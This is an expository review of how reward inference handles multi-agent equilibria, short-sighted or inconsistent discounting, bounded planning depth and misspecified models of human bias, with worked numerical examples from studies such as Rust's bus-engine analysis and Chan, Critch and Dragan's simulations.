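When several people act in the same environment, each person's Q-values depend on what the others do. The standard framework is a Markov game, an MDP in which everyone's actions together determine the rewards and the next state. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bergerson, 2021) reviews methods for inferring rewards in such games and concludes that Nash equilibrium describes people poorly and that more general kinds of equilibrium work better. In a logit QRE of a Markov game, each player takes an action with probability proportional to exp(λ × expected total reward), given how everyone, including that player, will behave later.

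This defines the players' probabilities only as the solution to a set of equations, which makes it awkward to fit. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) proposed a related concept, the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. Players take turns revising their actions, each making a logit response to the others' current actions. The equilibrium is the distribution of actions that this process settles into.

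The advantage is that the probability of one player's action, given the others' actions, is an ordinary logit formula. The analyst estimates the rewards by maximising the product of these conditional probabilities. Yu and colleagues proved that, with enough data, this gives the same estimates as maximising the full likelihood. They combined the method with adversarial IRL to handle large games with unknown rules.

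Yu and colleagues tested their method on simulated games. In one, a player tried to reach a target while an opponent tried to work out which target it was and block the way. The correlation between the inferred and true rewards averaged 0.69 across the two players, compared with 0.45 for an earlier method designed mainly for imitation. The demonstrators were computer programs trained on the true rewards, so the test does not show how well the method would work with people. Potential shaping remains a problem with several players, and Yu and colleagues dealt with it by splitting the learned reward, as Fu and colleagues had done.

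Despite its name, this equilibrium can differ greatly from a QRE. In asymmetric matching pennies with a prize of 9 and a precision of 1, it gives the same frequencies as the earlier model in which each player responds to the other's previous move.

Assuming the wrong equilibrium can seriously distort the inferred payoffs. In a QRE, Row plays Up 89% of the time whether Column plays Left or Right, because Row cannot see Column's move. An analyst who assumes that Row is responding to the actual move will infer that Up is better by 2.1 in both cases, and conclude that Row does not care what Column does. In fact, Up is better by 9 against Left and worse by 1 against Right.

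Bergerson argues that random noise is not enough to describe people in such settings, because many of their errors are systematic. One method in the review estimates each person's rewards and how many levels deep they reason about the others. It assumes that this depth is constant, but in a test on recordings of drivers merging into traffic, the depth seemed to change while the drivers were competing for position.

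## Short planning horizons and inconsistent discounting

The models in the last section assume that a person takes all later rewards into account and that the observer knows how steeply she discounts them. But people often act as if distant consequences hardly mattered. A person may not have thought that far ahead, she may care less about later rewards, or she may care about them today but stop caring when the time comes to act. An observer who picks the wrong explanation will misjudge what the rewards are worth to her.

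### Three kinds of short-sightedness

A discount function d(t) gives the weight a person puts on a reward t steps away. She values a sequence of rewards by multiplying each one by its weight and adding the results.

| Kind of short-sightedness | Weight on a reward t steps away |
|---|---|
| Cut-off planning horizon of n steps | 1 if t ≤ n, otherwise 0 |
| Low exponential discount factor γ | γᵗ |
| Hyperbolic discounting with steepness k | 1/(1 + kt) |

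Someone with a cut-off horizon gives full weight to rewards within n steps and none to later ones. An exponential discounter gives some weight to every future reward, but each extra step of delay reduces that weight by the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight falls quickly at first and then slowly. With k = 1, the first step of delay halves it, while the eleventh reduces it by 8%.

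Hyperbolic discounting can make preferences reverse as time passes. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who would rather have $100 now than $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. If k is 1 per day, the $100 is worth 100 to her now and the $110 is worth 55, but with the 30-day delay added they are worth 3.23 and 3.44. When the thirtieth day comes, she will prefer the $100. An exponential discounter never reverses her preference like this, because a day's wait multiplies both values by the same factor. Exponential discounting is the only kind with this property, a result that goes back to Robert Strotz in 1955. A cut-off horizon can also cause reversals, since a large reward may come within the horizon only after the person has set off towards a smaller one.

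### A near reward and a far reward

Suppose a person must choose now between a reward of 1 that is one step away and a reward of 4 that is five steps away, and she cannot change her mind later. If she plans only three steps ahead, she does not see the larger reward, so she takes the smaller one.

An observer who assumes full foresight and no discounting will infer that the near reward is worth more to her than the far one. An observer who knows that the rewards are 1 and 4, but allows for exponential discounting, will infer that γ > 4γ⁵, so γ⁴ < ¼ and γ is below about 0.71. Under hyperbolic discounting, 1/(1 + k) > 4/(1 + 5k), so k > 3.

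These explanations lead to different predictions. With a γ of 0.7, a reward of 4 three steps away is worth 1.37 now, so the person should prefer an immediate reward of 2. The three-step planner would wait for the 4, because she does not discount rewards within her planning horizon.

We can distinguish the explanations by changing the delays and rewards, but not by repeating the original choice. The table shows which reward four different people would take. All four take the near reward in the original problem.

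| Change to the problem | Far-sighted, values the near reward at 5 | Three-step planner | Exponential, γ = 0.6 | Hyperbolic, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | near | near | near | near |
| Far reward four steps away | near | near | near | far |
| Far reward three steps away | near | far | far | far |
| Both rewards one step later | near | near | near | far |
| Both rewards three steps later | near | indifferent | near | far |
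| Far reward ten times as large | far | near | far | far |

Only the three-step planner ignores the increase in the far reward, and only the hyperbolic discounter changes her choice when both rewards come one step later. Moving the far reward closer one step at a time would reveal the planner's horizon, but the exponential discounter in the table switches at the same point, so the observer would also need a test that separates the two, such as increasing the far reward.

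### Measuring how far ahead people plan

Board games are convenient for studying planning horizons because the researcher knows what the players want. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins.

Their model of a player scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a free space. It then explores possible continuations, starting with the most promising and dropping those that look bad. To allow for mistakes, it adds noise to the scores and occasionally misses a pattern. The researchers fitted the pattern weights, the amount of search and the other settings to each person's moves. They defined planning depth as the length of the best line of play the fitted model finds, counting both players'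 moves. In games between 40 people, the model predicted 41% of the moves it had not been fitted to.

Thirty people played five sessions against a computer. Their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. They gained 90 points on the Elo scale, a standard measure of playing strength, and the researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Depth also rose with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game. In another experiment, people planned less deeply when they had less time per move, as expected if the depth measure reflects how much people think.

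The estimated depths were mostly between 4 and 6 moves, more than players reported and more than some earlier studies had found. Van Opheusden and colleagues caution that the later moves in such a plan are only loosely worked out, and that their model often keeps searching after further search has stopped affecting its choice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, studied language models playing the same game and used the models' written reasoning to identify which moves they considered. The models often wrote about later moves, but a rule that ignored everything beyond the next move predicted their choices best.

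People seem to plan much less deeply in a game they have never played before. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 302 people played each other once at each of several unfamiliar games, as well as tic-tac-toe. The researchers compared a model that looks one step ahead with a model that looks about five steps ahead and evaluates positions in a more sophisticated way. Over 9,892 moves, the one-step model assigned people's moves about 1.7 times the probability that the deeper model did, on average. It described play best in 37 of the 41 games. The exceptions included tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and some games in which the first player to complete a line loses. Deeper models did about as well as shallow ones late in a game, when few moves remain to consider.

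One study followed people as they gained practice and the other observed first attempts, so their results do not directly conflict. But practice probably does not explain the whole gap between planning one step ahead and planning four to six, because depth rose by only about one move over the five laboratory sessions. The studies also scored positions differently, and a player who recognises a promising pattern can make the same move as one who works out where it leads, so part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured depth.

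Planning depth also varies with the problem. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, asked people to draw a path through all the "gems" on a grid without visiting any point twice. Some problems could be solved by always heading for the nearest gem, while others required planning up to eight gems ahead. They compared the first attempts of 65 people with eight versions of a planner that differed only in depth. At each level of difficulty, the version with the minimum depth needed matched people's behaviour best. An observer who measures someone's planning depth on easy problems could therefore badly underestimate how far ahead she will plan on a hard one.

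### Latent inference budgets

The logit rule does not capture this effect of difficulty, because it makes the probability of an action depend on its true value and not on how hard that value is to work out. For example, a person in a maze might prefer an orange star to a blue one and go to the orange star when the way is obvious. In another maze, the best path to each star is just as long as before, but the route to the orange star is harder to find, so she goes to the blue one. A logit model with fixed rewards and precision predicts the same choice in both mazes, because neither the value of the stars nor the length of the best paths has changed.

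Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat the amount of thinking as an unknown to infer along with the rewards. The analyst picks a search procedure that can stop at any time and still suggest an action. If n is the number of steps the person runs it for, the probability of action a in state s is

P(a | s) = Σₙ P(n) P(a | s, n)

where P(n) is the probability that she stops after n steps. The analyst then looks for the rewards and the distribution P(n) that make the observed actions most probable. This is practical because a search of 20 steps passes through all the shorter searches on the way, so one run gives the predictions for every n.

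The method worked well on simulated maze walkers that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. It predicted 44% of their next moves, compared with 20% for a logit model, and recovered their search depths almost perfectly. The logit model estimated about the same precision for all the walkers, so it did not capture how they differed. However, Jacob and colleagues had generated the walkers' behaviour with the same search procedure they fitted.

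The results with people were more modest. In human chess games, the method predicted 44.2% of moves when the budget could vary with the player's rating, compared with 43.8% for an existing method that varies how much players rely on search. The estimated budgets rose with the strength of the player and the opponent, and with the time available. In a game where one player describes a colour and the other picks it out, the method predicted the intended colour about as well as a logit model did. When the researchers grouped players by skill, the method inferred that the more successful ones reasoned more about the listener. These results suggest that the budgets measure something real, but they do not show how well the method infers unknown preferences, since everyone in both games was trying to win.

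People may also save effort by choosing among familiar routines. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a person who takes a taxi across a city because she considered only taxis and walking, although borrowing a friend's bicycle would have been faster. An observer who assumes that she considered every option may conclude that she enjoys sitting in taxis. When Cundy and Filan allowed for such routines, they predicted players' goals much better in Wikispeedia, a game in which people follow links from one Wikipedia article to another.

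### The bus engines of Madison, Wisconsin

Outside games, the observer often has to estimate rewards and foresight from the same decisions. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher decided whether to replace each bus's engine. Keeping an old engine becomes more expensive as its mileage grows, partly because breakdowns annoy passengers. A replacement costs several thousand dollars but resets the mileage to zero.

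Rust had ten years of monthly records for 104 buses. He let unobserved circumstances, such as a busy workshop, affect each decision, and used the soft Bellman equation to calculate the probability of replacement at each mileage. He then estimated Zurcher's costs under two assumptions. The far-sighted manager had a monthly discount factor of 0.9999, and the myopic one had a factor of 0, so he cared only about the current month. The results for the 37 buses from 1975 were:

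| | Far-sighted | Myopic |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost, in units of the model | 10.08 | 7.64 |
| Rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles, same units | 0.0023 | 0.0715 |
| The same rise in dollars | $1.70 | $70 |
| Extra monthly cost at 300,000 miles | about $100 | about $4,200 |
| Log-likelihood | −3304.2 | −3306.0 |

The dollar figures use the actual replacement cost for these buses, $7,513, to set the scale. Under the myopic assumption, running costs rise about 40 times as fast. A manager who ignores the future has no reason to replace an engine unless it pays for itself within the month, so only very high running costs, or unobserved circumstances, can explain why Zurcher replaced any. Rust considered such costs implausible.

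The fit alone is less decisive. The far-sighted model fits these 37 buses only slightly better than the myopic model, and a test of the myopic model gives a p-value of 0.053. In *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, Ferrall (2021) rebuilt the data set from the raw records and found small errors in the original coding, and the p-value rose to 0.078. The abstract published with the paper's replication data describes the p-values for all six of Rust's main tests as essentially unchanged. For all 104 buses, Rust's far-sighted model had a log-likelihood 6.4 higher than the myopic model, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times if Zurcher were myopic.

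But even this difference depends on the assumption that running costs rise in a straight line with mileage. Rust also tried other shapes. For all the buses together, the part of the log-likelihood that comes from the replacement decisions was:

| Shape of the running-cost curve | Far-sighted | Myopic |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −300.3 | −306.6 |
| Square root | −299.3 | −302.7 |
| Quadratic | −297.9 | −299.3 |
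| Cubic | −296.5 | −296.4 |
| Any shape | −261.6 | −261.6 |

As the cost curve becomes more flexible, the far-sighted model loses its advantage. If costs can take any shape, both models reproduce the observed replacement rate at every mileage exactly. Rust concluded that the data cannot identify the discount factor without prior knowledge of the costs. Even with straight-line costs, he could not estimate it precisely, because a higher replacement cost and a lower discount factor both make a manager wait longer before replacing. Discount factors of 0.98 and 0.999999 fitted almost equally well.

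The choice of model still matters for predictions. Both straight-line models predict the same number of replacements at the price the company paid, but the myopic one predicts a much stronger response to a change in price. Their predictions also differ for very old engines. At 450,000 miles, the far-sighted model gives a 7% chance of replacement each month and the myopic one more than 20%. No engine in the data had run that far, and very few observations were beyond 300,000 miles, so Rust showed Zurcher the curves from several models and asked which best described what he did. Zurcher picked those that levelled off at 7% or 8%, in line with the far-sighted model.

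The manager's response to news about the future could have provided a test of myopia. If the company had announced that it would scrap certain buses in a year, a far-sighted manager would have become less willing to give them new engines, while a myopic one would have carried on as before, since the announcement would not have affected the current month's costs.

### Naive and sophisticated planners

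A hyperbolic discounter's choices depend on whether she expects to change her mind. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a person deciding whether to join a gym. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. Joining has a reward of −1. If she joins, she can then exercise, for a reward of −16 followed by a benefit of 30 one step later, or go home. Going home has a reward of 0 whether or not she has joined.

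Before joining, she values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. Once she is at the gym, the effort is immediate and the benefit is one step away. Exercising is now worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. What she does depends on how she plans:

- A resolute person sticks to the original plan, so she joins and exercises.
- A naive person expects to follow the plan. She joins, then goes home without exercising.
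- A sophisticated person foresees that she would not exercise, so she never joins.

An observer who assumes exponential discounting will misread at least two of these people. The naive person pays for a membership and then leaves, which looks like a mistake unless that person likes being a member. The sophisticated person seems not to value fitness much. The observer would infer that the benefit of exercise is worth less than 17 to her if she does not discount at all, or that her discount factor is below 0.59 if the benefit is worth 30. Offering her a contract that forced her to exercise would help the observer detect the error. She would pay up to 1 for it on top of the membership fee, whereas an exponential discounter has no reason to pay to remove their own options.

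Evans and colleagues express both kinds of planning in one pair of formulas. Let Q(s, a, d) be the value that a person now places on taking action a in state s after a delay of d steps. Then

Q(s, a, d) = r(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[Q(s′, a′, d + 1)]

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(λQ(s, a, d))

where E is the average over the next state s′ and the next action a′. When she acts, the delay is zero, so her real choice probabilities are P(a | s, 0). The two types differ only in how they predict a′. A naive person uses P(a′ | s′, d + 1), as if she would still see things the way she does now. A sophisticated person uses P(a′ | s′, 0), which is how she will really choose.

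With a precision of 1, the naive person thinks she will exercise 88% of the time if she joins. Joining therefore seems worth −1 + 0.88 × 2 = 0.76, and she joins 68% of the time. The sophisticated person knows the true figure is 27%. For her, joining is worth −1 + 0.27 × 2 = −0.46, and she joins 39% of the time. Once they have joined, both exercise 27% of the time, so an observer who sees only members' behaviour cannot tell the two types apart.

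### The café and the donut shop

Evans and colleagues used these formulas to infer preferences from short walks through a grid of streets. The walker wants to eat and can choose a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a donut shop. Alice sets out on the shortest route to the café, but it passes a donut shop and she goes in there instead. This is odd whichever place she prefers, because the other donut shop was closer to where she started. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop on Alice's route.

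Alice behaves like a naive planner and Beth like a sophisticated one. On a simpler map, the only donut shop is three steps from the start. The café is two steps beyond it, or seven steps from the start by a detour. A donut is worth 6, the café is worth 14, k is 1 and there is no noise. At the start, the discounted value of the donut is 6/4 = 1.5 and that of the café is 14/6 ≈ 2.3, so Alice heads for the café by the shorter route. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth 6 and the café 14/3 ≈ 4.7, so she goes in. Beth foresees that she would also go in if she passed the shop, so she compares the donut, at 1.5, with the café by the detour, at 14/8 = 1.75, and takes the detour.

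Alice's route implies that the café is worth between 9 and 18. Below 9, she would have wanted the donut from the start, and above 18, she would have walked past the shop. Beth's detour implies a value between 12 and 18, since above 18 she could have taken the direct route without stopping for the donut.

In the full model, the observer is also unsure about k, the precision, the walker's beliefs and whether she discounts at all. Evans and colleagues gave each of these a uniform prior over a limited range and calculated the posterior for every combination on a grid of values. They also gave each restaurant an immediate and a delayed utility, so that a donut could be tempting at first but less good overall. The model infers from Alice's route that either she is naive or her choices are very noisy. If the noodle shop is closed, another explanation for Beth's route is that she was heading there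 without knowing it was closed.

In one example, a person walks to the donut shop twice and to the café once, taking Beth's detour on the way to the café. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, although she chose donuts more often. This probability rises if the observer initially considers very noisy choices less likely. A model without inconsistent discounting infers that she prefers donuts and can explain the detour only as noise.

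Nobody knew the walkers' true preferences, because the researchers had made the walks up. They therefore compared the model's conclusions with human judgements in three experiments:

- In one, 120 people rated four explanations of Alice's or Beth's route, after seeing earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. The highest ratings went to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth.
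- In another, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, without having seen any earlier walks. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked temptation lower, because it explains the routes only if the café's value falls in a narrow range.
- In the last, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54% of them thought that the person preferred the café.

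The final result is weak evidence that people agree with the model. The reported margin of error is 7 percentage points, so an even split is possible. The share of judges who favour the café also differs in kind from one observer's degree of confidence. Still, the experiments show that people don't simply assume that someone likes best whatever she chooses most often. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better standard than human judgement for testing such methods.

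The model treats the undiscounted utilities as the person's real preferences. This is also a judgement about welfare, and Alice would disagree with it when she is at the door of the donut shop.

### Recovering rewards when discounting is not exponential

Skalse and Abate proved that a person's behaviour leaves her rewards ambiguous even if the observer has unlimited data and knows exactly how she discounts, how precise her choices are and whether she is naive or sophisticated. The ambiguity is much like the one that potential shaping creates under exponential discounting. The observer can add any constant to the Q-values of all the actions in a state, and some reward function will fit the result. The proofs cover tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps.

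Under exponential discounting, this ambiguity does no harm if the observer only wants to know the best policy in the same environment with the same discount factor. It becomes a problem when she wants to advise someone who discounts inconsistently. Both sets of rewards below fit the person at the gym:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Going home without joining | 0 | 0 |
| Joining | −1 | 14 |
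| Exercising | −16 | −46 |
| Going home from the gym | 0 | −30 |
| Benefit of exercise | 30 | 30 |

Under the second set, the person likes joining but hates being at the gym. Before joining, she values joining and exercising at 14 − 46/2 + 30/3 = 1, and joining and then going home at 14 − 30/2 = −1. Once at the gym, she values exercising 1 less than going home. The first set gives the same three results, so a naive person would behave the same under both sets, and so would a sophisticated one. But an adviser who thinks that delay should not matter would reach opposite conclusions, because joining and exercising is worth 13 without discounting under the first set and −2 under the second.

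Skalse and Abate showed that the problem in the gym example arises in almost any environment. Whatever the person's true rewards, some other reward function produces the same behaviour but gives an exponential discounter a different best policy, as long as the person and the exponential discounter discount the first step differently. The person at the gym discounts the first step by a factor of ½, so we cannot tell from her behaviour alone what would be best for her with any other discount factor.

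The theorem shows that such alternatives exist, but does not show that they are plausible. An observer who knows that going home from the gym is worth 0 can rule out the second set of rewards. To work out the other rewards, she would also need to know what the benefit of exercise is worth, because the person never has to choose whether to enjoy it.

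## Errors in inferred preferences when the model of the person is wrong

Even an observer who knows exactly how someone plans and discounts cannot always recover that person's rewards. In practice the observer does not know this, and fits a model that differs from the process that produced the choices, which statisticians call misspecification. The harm it does depends on the kind of error and on what the observer will use the inferred rewards for.

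### Random and systematic errors

Suppose the view from the lake road is worth ten minutes to the driver, her precision is 0.17 per minute, and the lake road takes ten minutes longer than the motorway. If she knew this, she would take each road half the time. But she believes the lake road takes only five minutes longer, so she takes it 70% of the time. An observer who assumes she knows the real delay will infer that the view is worth 15 minutes to her. After 100 mornings, the standard error of this estimate is about 1.3 minutes. After 10,000 mornings, it is 0.13 minutes, but the estimate is still five minutes too high.

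Now suppose her guesses about the delay are too high on some mornings and too low on others, but right on average. Her errors then act like extra noise. An observer who watches her at several delays will estimate a lower precision but still find that she is indifferent at ten minutes. Random errors cancel in this way only if the model gives them roughly the right form. In the lists of gambles discussed earlier, random errors pulled people towards the middle of the list and looked like an attitude to risk.

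*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People often underestimate how long a task will take. A model with only random errors cannot use this tendency to explain her behaviour, so it cannot tell whether she wanted to finish earlier or even later than she did. Assuming the wrong bias may be no better. An observer who attributes the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant acting on that conclusion might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

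### Simulated people with known biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much such mistakes matter. They used simulated people, because an experimenter cannot choose which biases a real person has or check the inferred rewards against her true ones. Each simulated person solves the Bellman equation with one part of it changed:

| Part of the equation | Change | Bias |
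|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Average weighted by the logit rule | Noisy choice |
| Transition probabilities | Raised to the power n, then rescaled | Illusion of control, if n is above 1 |
| Transition probabilities | Multiplied by exp(ω × value of the outcome), then rescaled | Optimism if ω is positive, pessimism if negative |
| Reward | Logarithm of its size, with losses multiplied by c | Loss aversion and weak response to large amounts |
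| Reward plus future value | Moved towards the largest single reward | Attention to the peak of an experience |
| Discounting | Lower γ, a cut-off horizon or hyperbolic discounting | Short-sightedness |

For example, the gate on the driver's lake road is open 80% of the time, and an open gate is worth 7.2 to her. If ω is 0.5, she multiplies the weight on an open gate by exp(3.6) and acts as if it were open 99% of the time.

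The main test used 20 small random MDPs with ten states and two actions, in which each action led to one of two randomly chosen states. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and updated her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Chan and her co-authors scored her by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability she finally gives to the true reward function. If all 64 candidates are equally likely at the start, she scores ln 64, or 4.16, if she learns nothing and zero if she becomes certain of the truth.

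An observer who knew exactly how the person was biased often learned more than she would have learned from a perfectly rational person. Every kind of bias except the distortion of rewards had this effect at some strength. After 30 steps, strong optimism (ω = 3.16) gave the best inferences, followed by an n of 0.1, which describes someone who acts almost as if all possible outcomes were equally likely, and then logit noise with a precision of 10. These were the most informative strengths of each bias, and many other strengths, especially the extreme ones, made inference worse.

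A driving simulation gave a similar result. The driver wants to merge between two slower cars while keeping up her speed, and the observer considers four weights she might put on speed. An observer who learns nothing scores ln 4, or 1.386.

| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.69 | 50% |
| 5 steps | 0.82 | 44% |
| 7 steps | 1.38 | 25% |

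A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way however much she cares about speed, so the observer learns almost nothing about that preference. If she plans fewer steps ahead and cares enough about speed, she tries to overtake by going off the road, without foreseeing where this leads. The observer can then infer how much she cares about speed from her worse driving.

### Why a bias can be informative

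The mutual information between a person's rewards θ and her policy π measures how much the policy can reveal:

I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ | π)

H(θ) is the entropy of the observer's beliefs before she sees the policy, and H(θ | π) is the average entropy afterwards. If everyone behaves the same way whatever their rewards, the two are equal and she learns nothing about their rewards from the policy.

The driving results fit this account closely. If two of the four weights led to overtaking and two to merging, the observer could always narrow the weight down to two candidates, for a log loss of ln 2 = 0.69. If only one weight led to overtaking, she would identify it a quarter of the time and otherwise be left with three candidates, for an average log loss of ¾ ln 3 = 0.82. These two values are the log losses at horizons of three and five steps.

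Chan and colleagues prove that the difference can be as large as we like. Suppose one action gives a reward of θ, which could be any whole number from 1 to N, and another gives no reward. A rational person always takes the first action, so her policy reveals nothing about θ. Under the logit rule, the probability of taking it is different for every θ, so the policy reveals θ exactly, just as the driver's inconsistency revealed the value of the view.

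The proof applies to the exact policy, but an observer has only a sample of choices. With a precision of 1, a person takes the worthless action about once in 8,100 choices if θ is 9 and about once in 22,000 if θ is 10. An observer would need tens of thousands of choices to distinguish the two values of θ.

### Treating a biased person as merely noisy

Chan and her co-authors also tested an observer who assumed logit noise when the simulated person had a different bias. This wrong assumption made the observer's inferences far worse than any of the biases did when the observer modelled them correctly. The inferences could be worse than the prior, and in those cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour.

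The three-step planner from the last section shows how such errors can arise. She always takes the near reward of 1, and the observer initially thinks the far reward is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. An observer who knows her planning horizon keeps these probabilities at 50%, because she would make the same choice either way. An observer who assumes full foresight and a precision of 1 expects the near choice 73% of the time if the far reward is worth 0 and 5% of the time if it is worth 4. If it is in fact worth 4, one choice lowers this observer's probability for the true value from 50% to 6%, and five choices lower it to about 1 in 870,000.

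An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid the worst errors. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one who assumed logit noise. Confusing a cut-off horizon with a low discount factor also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. But the observer needed a precise model of the bias to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

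These results are from 2021 and used only simulated people. A real person may have several biases at once, including some that nobody has described. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that robots can learn more from them, but they did not test this. The simulations raised the questions of how accurate a model has to be and how to make it more accurate, and later research has concentrated on these.

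### How much error a model can tolerate

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They measure a model's error as the relative entropy of the person's real choice probabilities with respect to the assumed ones.

When actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, then for any assumed model and any data there is a possible person whose choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to the model's, and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones, but whose rewards are very far from the estimate. Hong and her co-authors construct this person by changing the model only at the exact actions in the data. For example, if the observer saw an angle of 12.3 degrees, they add a very narrow spike to the probability density at 12.3, which contains almost no probability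 but greatly changes the likelihood. Hong and her co-authors consider such a person unlikely to exist.

The encouraging result requires the logarithm of each choice probability to be a curve in the reward parameters that bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, this means that once an action has become less attractive as a reward rises, it cannot become more attractive again as the reward rises further. The expected squared error in the inferred rewards is then at most

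(2/c) × average relative entropy

The driver who misjudges the delay satisfies this condition if the view is worth between 0 and 20 minutes. Her real probability of taking the lake road is 70% and the model's is 50%, so the relative entropy is 0.083. The smallest value of c over this range is 0.0019. The formula gives a maximum error of 9 minutes, and the actual error is 5. Because the formula bounds the squared error, reducing the relative entropy to a quarter halves the maximum error. The bound weakens quickly as choices become nearly certain, because the logit curve is then almost flat and c is close to zero.

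Hong and colleagues also tested simulated biases and real human demonstrations, in grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game. Small errors in the model of the person did not lead to large errors in the inferred rewards. They caution that even a small error in the rewards can matter a great deal if a machine acts on them in an unfamiliar environment.

Skalse and Abate (2024) ask what an observer can guarantee for every possible reward function, and their results are more pessimistic. An observer who uses the Boltzmann-rational or soft planning model can get the precision wrong and still rank all policies correctly, because this error only multiplies all the rewards by the same number. With any other error, she cannot guarantee a correct ranking. If she only wants to find the best policy, the Boltzmann-rational model also works for anyone who takes every action at least sometimes and the best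 ones most often. A model that assumes perfect choice is not robust to any error.

A wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about where actions lead removes any guarantee, however small the mistake. On a scale where 1 is the greatest possible difference between two reward functions, the observer cannot be sure of an error below 0.5. The reason is potential shaping, which leaves behaviour unchanged only for one particular discount factor. An observer who assumes that the driver's discount factor is 0.9 cannot choose between these two sets of rewards:

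| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 4 | 4 |
| Lake road | −1 | 143 |
| Stopping at the lake | 8 | −192 |
| Driving past the lake | 2 | −198 |
| Value of the lake road if γ = 0.9 | 4.76 | 4.76 |
| Value of the lake road if γ = 0.91 | 4.82 | 3.22 |

If her discount factor is really 0.91, she should take the lake road under the first set and the motorway under the second. With a smaller error in the discount factor, the rewards would have to be even more extreme for the recommended roads to differ, but the theorem allows rewards of any size.

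An observer who knew that every reward was between -10 and 10 could rule out the second set. The lake road would be the best choice under all the remaining sets, and its value would differ between them by about 0.1. Hong and her co-authors reach their more hopeful conclusion partly because they limit the size of rewards and assume that only one reward function fits. The two papers are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that prior knowledge about plausible rewards is as important as a good model of behaviour.

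Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model of choice is safe against arbitrarily small errors in the choice probabilities. With a precision of 1, a person who prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time, so a tiny error in the model could reverse the inferred preference. This matters little if the person is nearly indifferent, and Skalse and Abate suggest excluding such cases by requiring rewards to have some minimum size.

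### Learning how people plan

If nobody knows which biases a person has, an algorithm might learn how she plans from data. Shah and colleagues tried this with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and predicts a policy. After training the network to imitate someone's planning, they could hold it fixed and adjust the rewards until the predicted policy matched the observed one.

An observer cannot infer both a person's rewards and how she plans from her behaviour without further assumptions, because the data would fit someone who tries to avoid her rewards just as well as someone who seeks them. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They then compared two additional assumptions. The first is that the observer knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks. The second is that the person is close to optimal, so training starts from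 a network that imitates perfect planning.

The experiments simulated twelve kinds of people walking through 14-by-14 grids. Some discounted hyperbolically, planned only a few steps ahead or misjudged the chance of slipping, and half also had logit noise in their choices. Each method used 8,000 demonstrated policies, and the known-rewards version had the rewards for 7,000 of them. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn using the inferred rewards.

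| Person | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes logit | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Exact planner, assumes optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 98% |
| Naive hyperbolic | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% | 96% |
| Naive hyperbolic with noise | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
| Noise only | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 9% |
| Average of all twelve | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

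Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. But the network could only approximate good planning, and for people whose choices had no noise, the error from this approximation outweighed the benefit of learning the planner. For a naive hyperbolic discounter, an exact planner that wrongly assumed optimal behaviour did better than any of the networks, but it failed badly when the person's choices were noisy.

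Without the initial training on optimal behaviour, the version with no known rewards earned only 3% of the maximum. Yet it was the best at predicting what people would do, getting 72% of an optimal person's actions right in new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started from optimal planning. It had learned to predict behaviour using rewards that meant almost nothing. Choosing a method by its predictions alone would therefore have meant choosing the worst one for finding out what people want.

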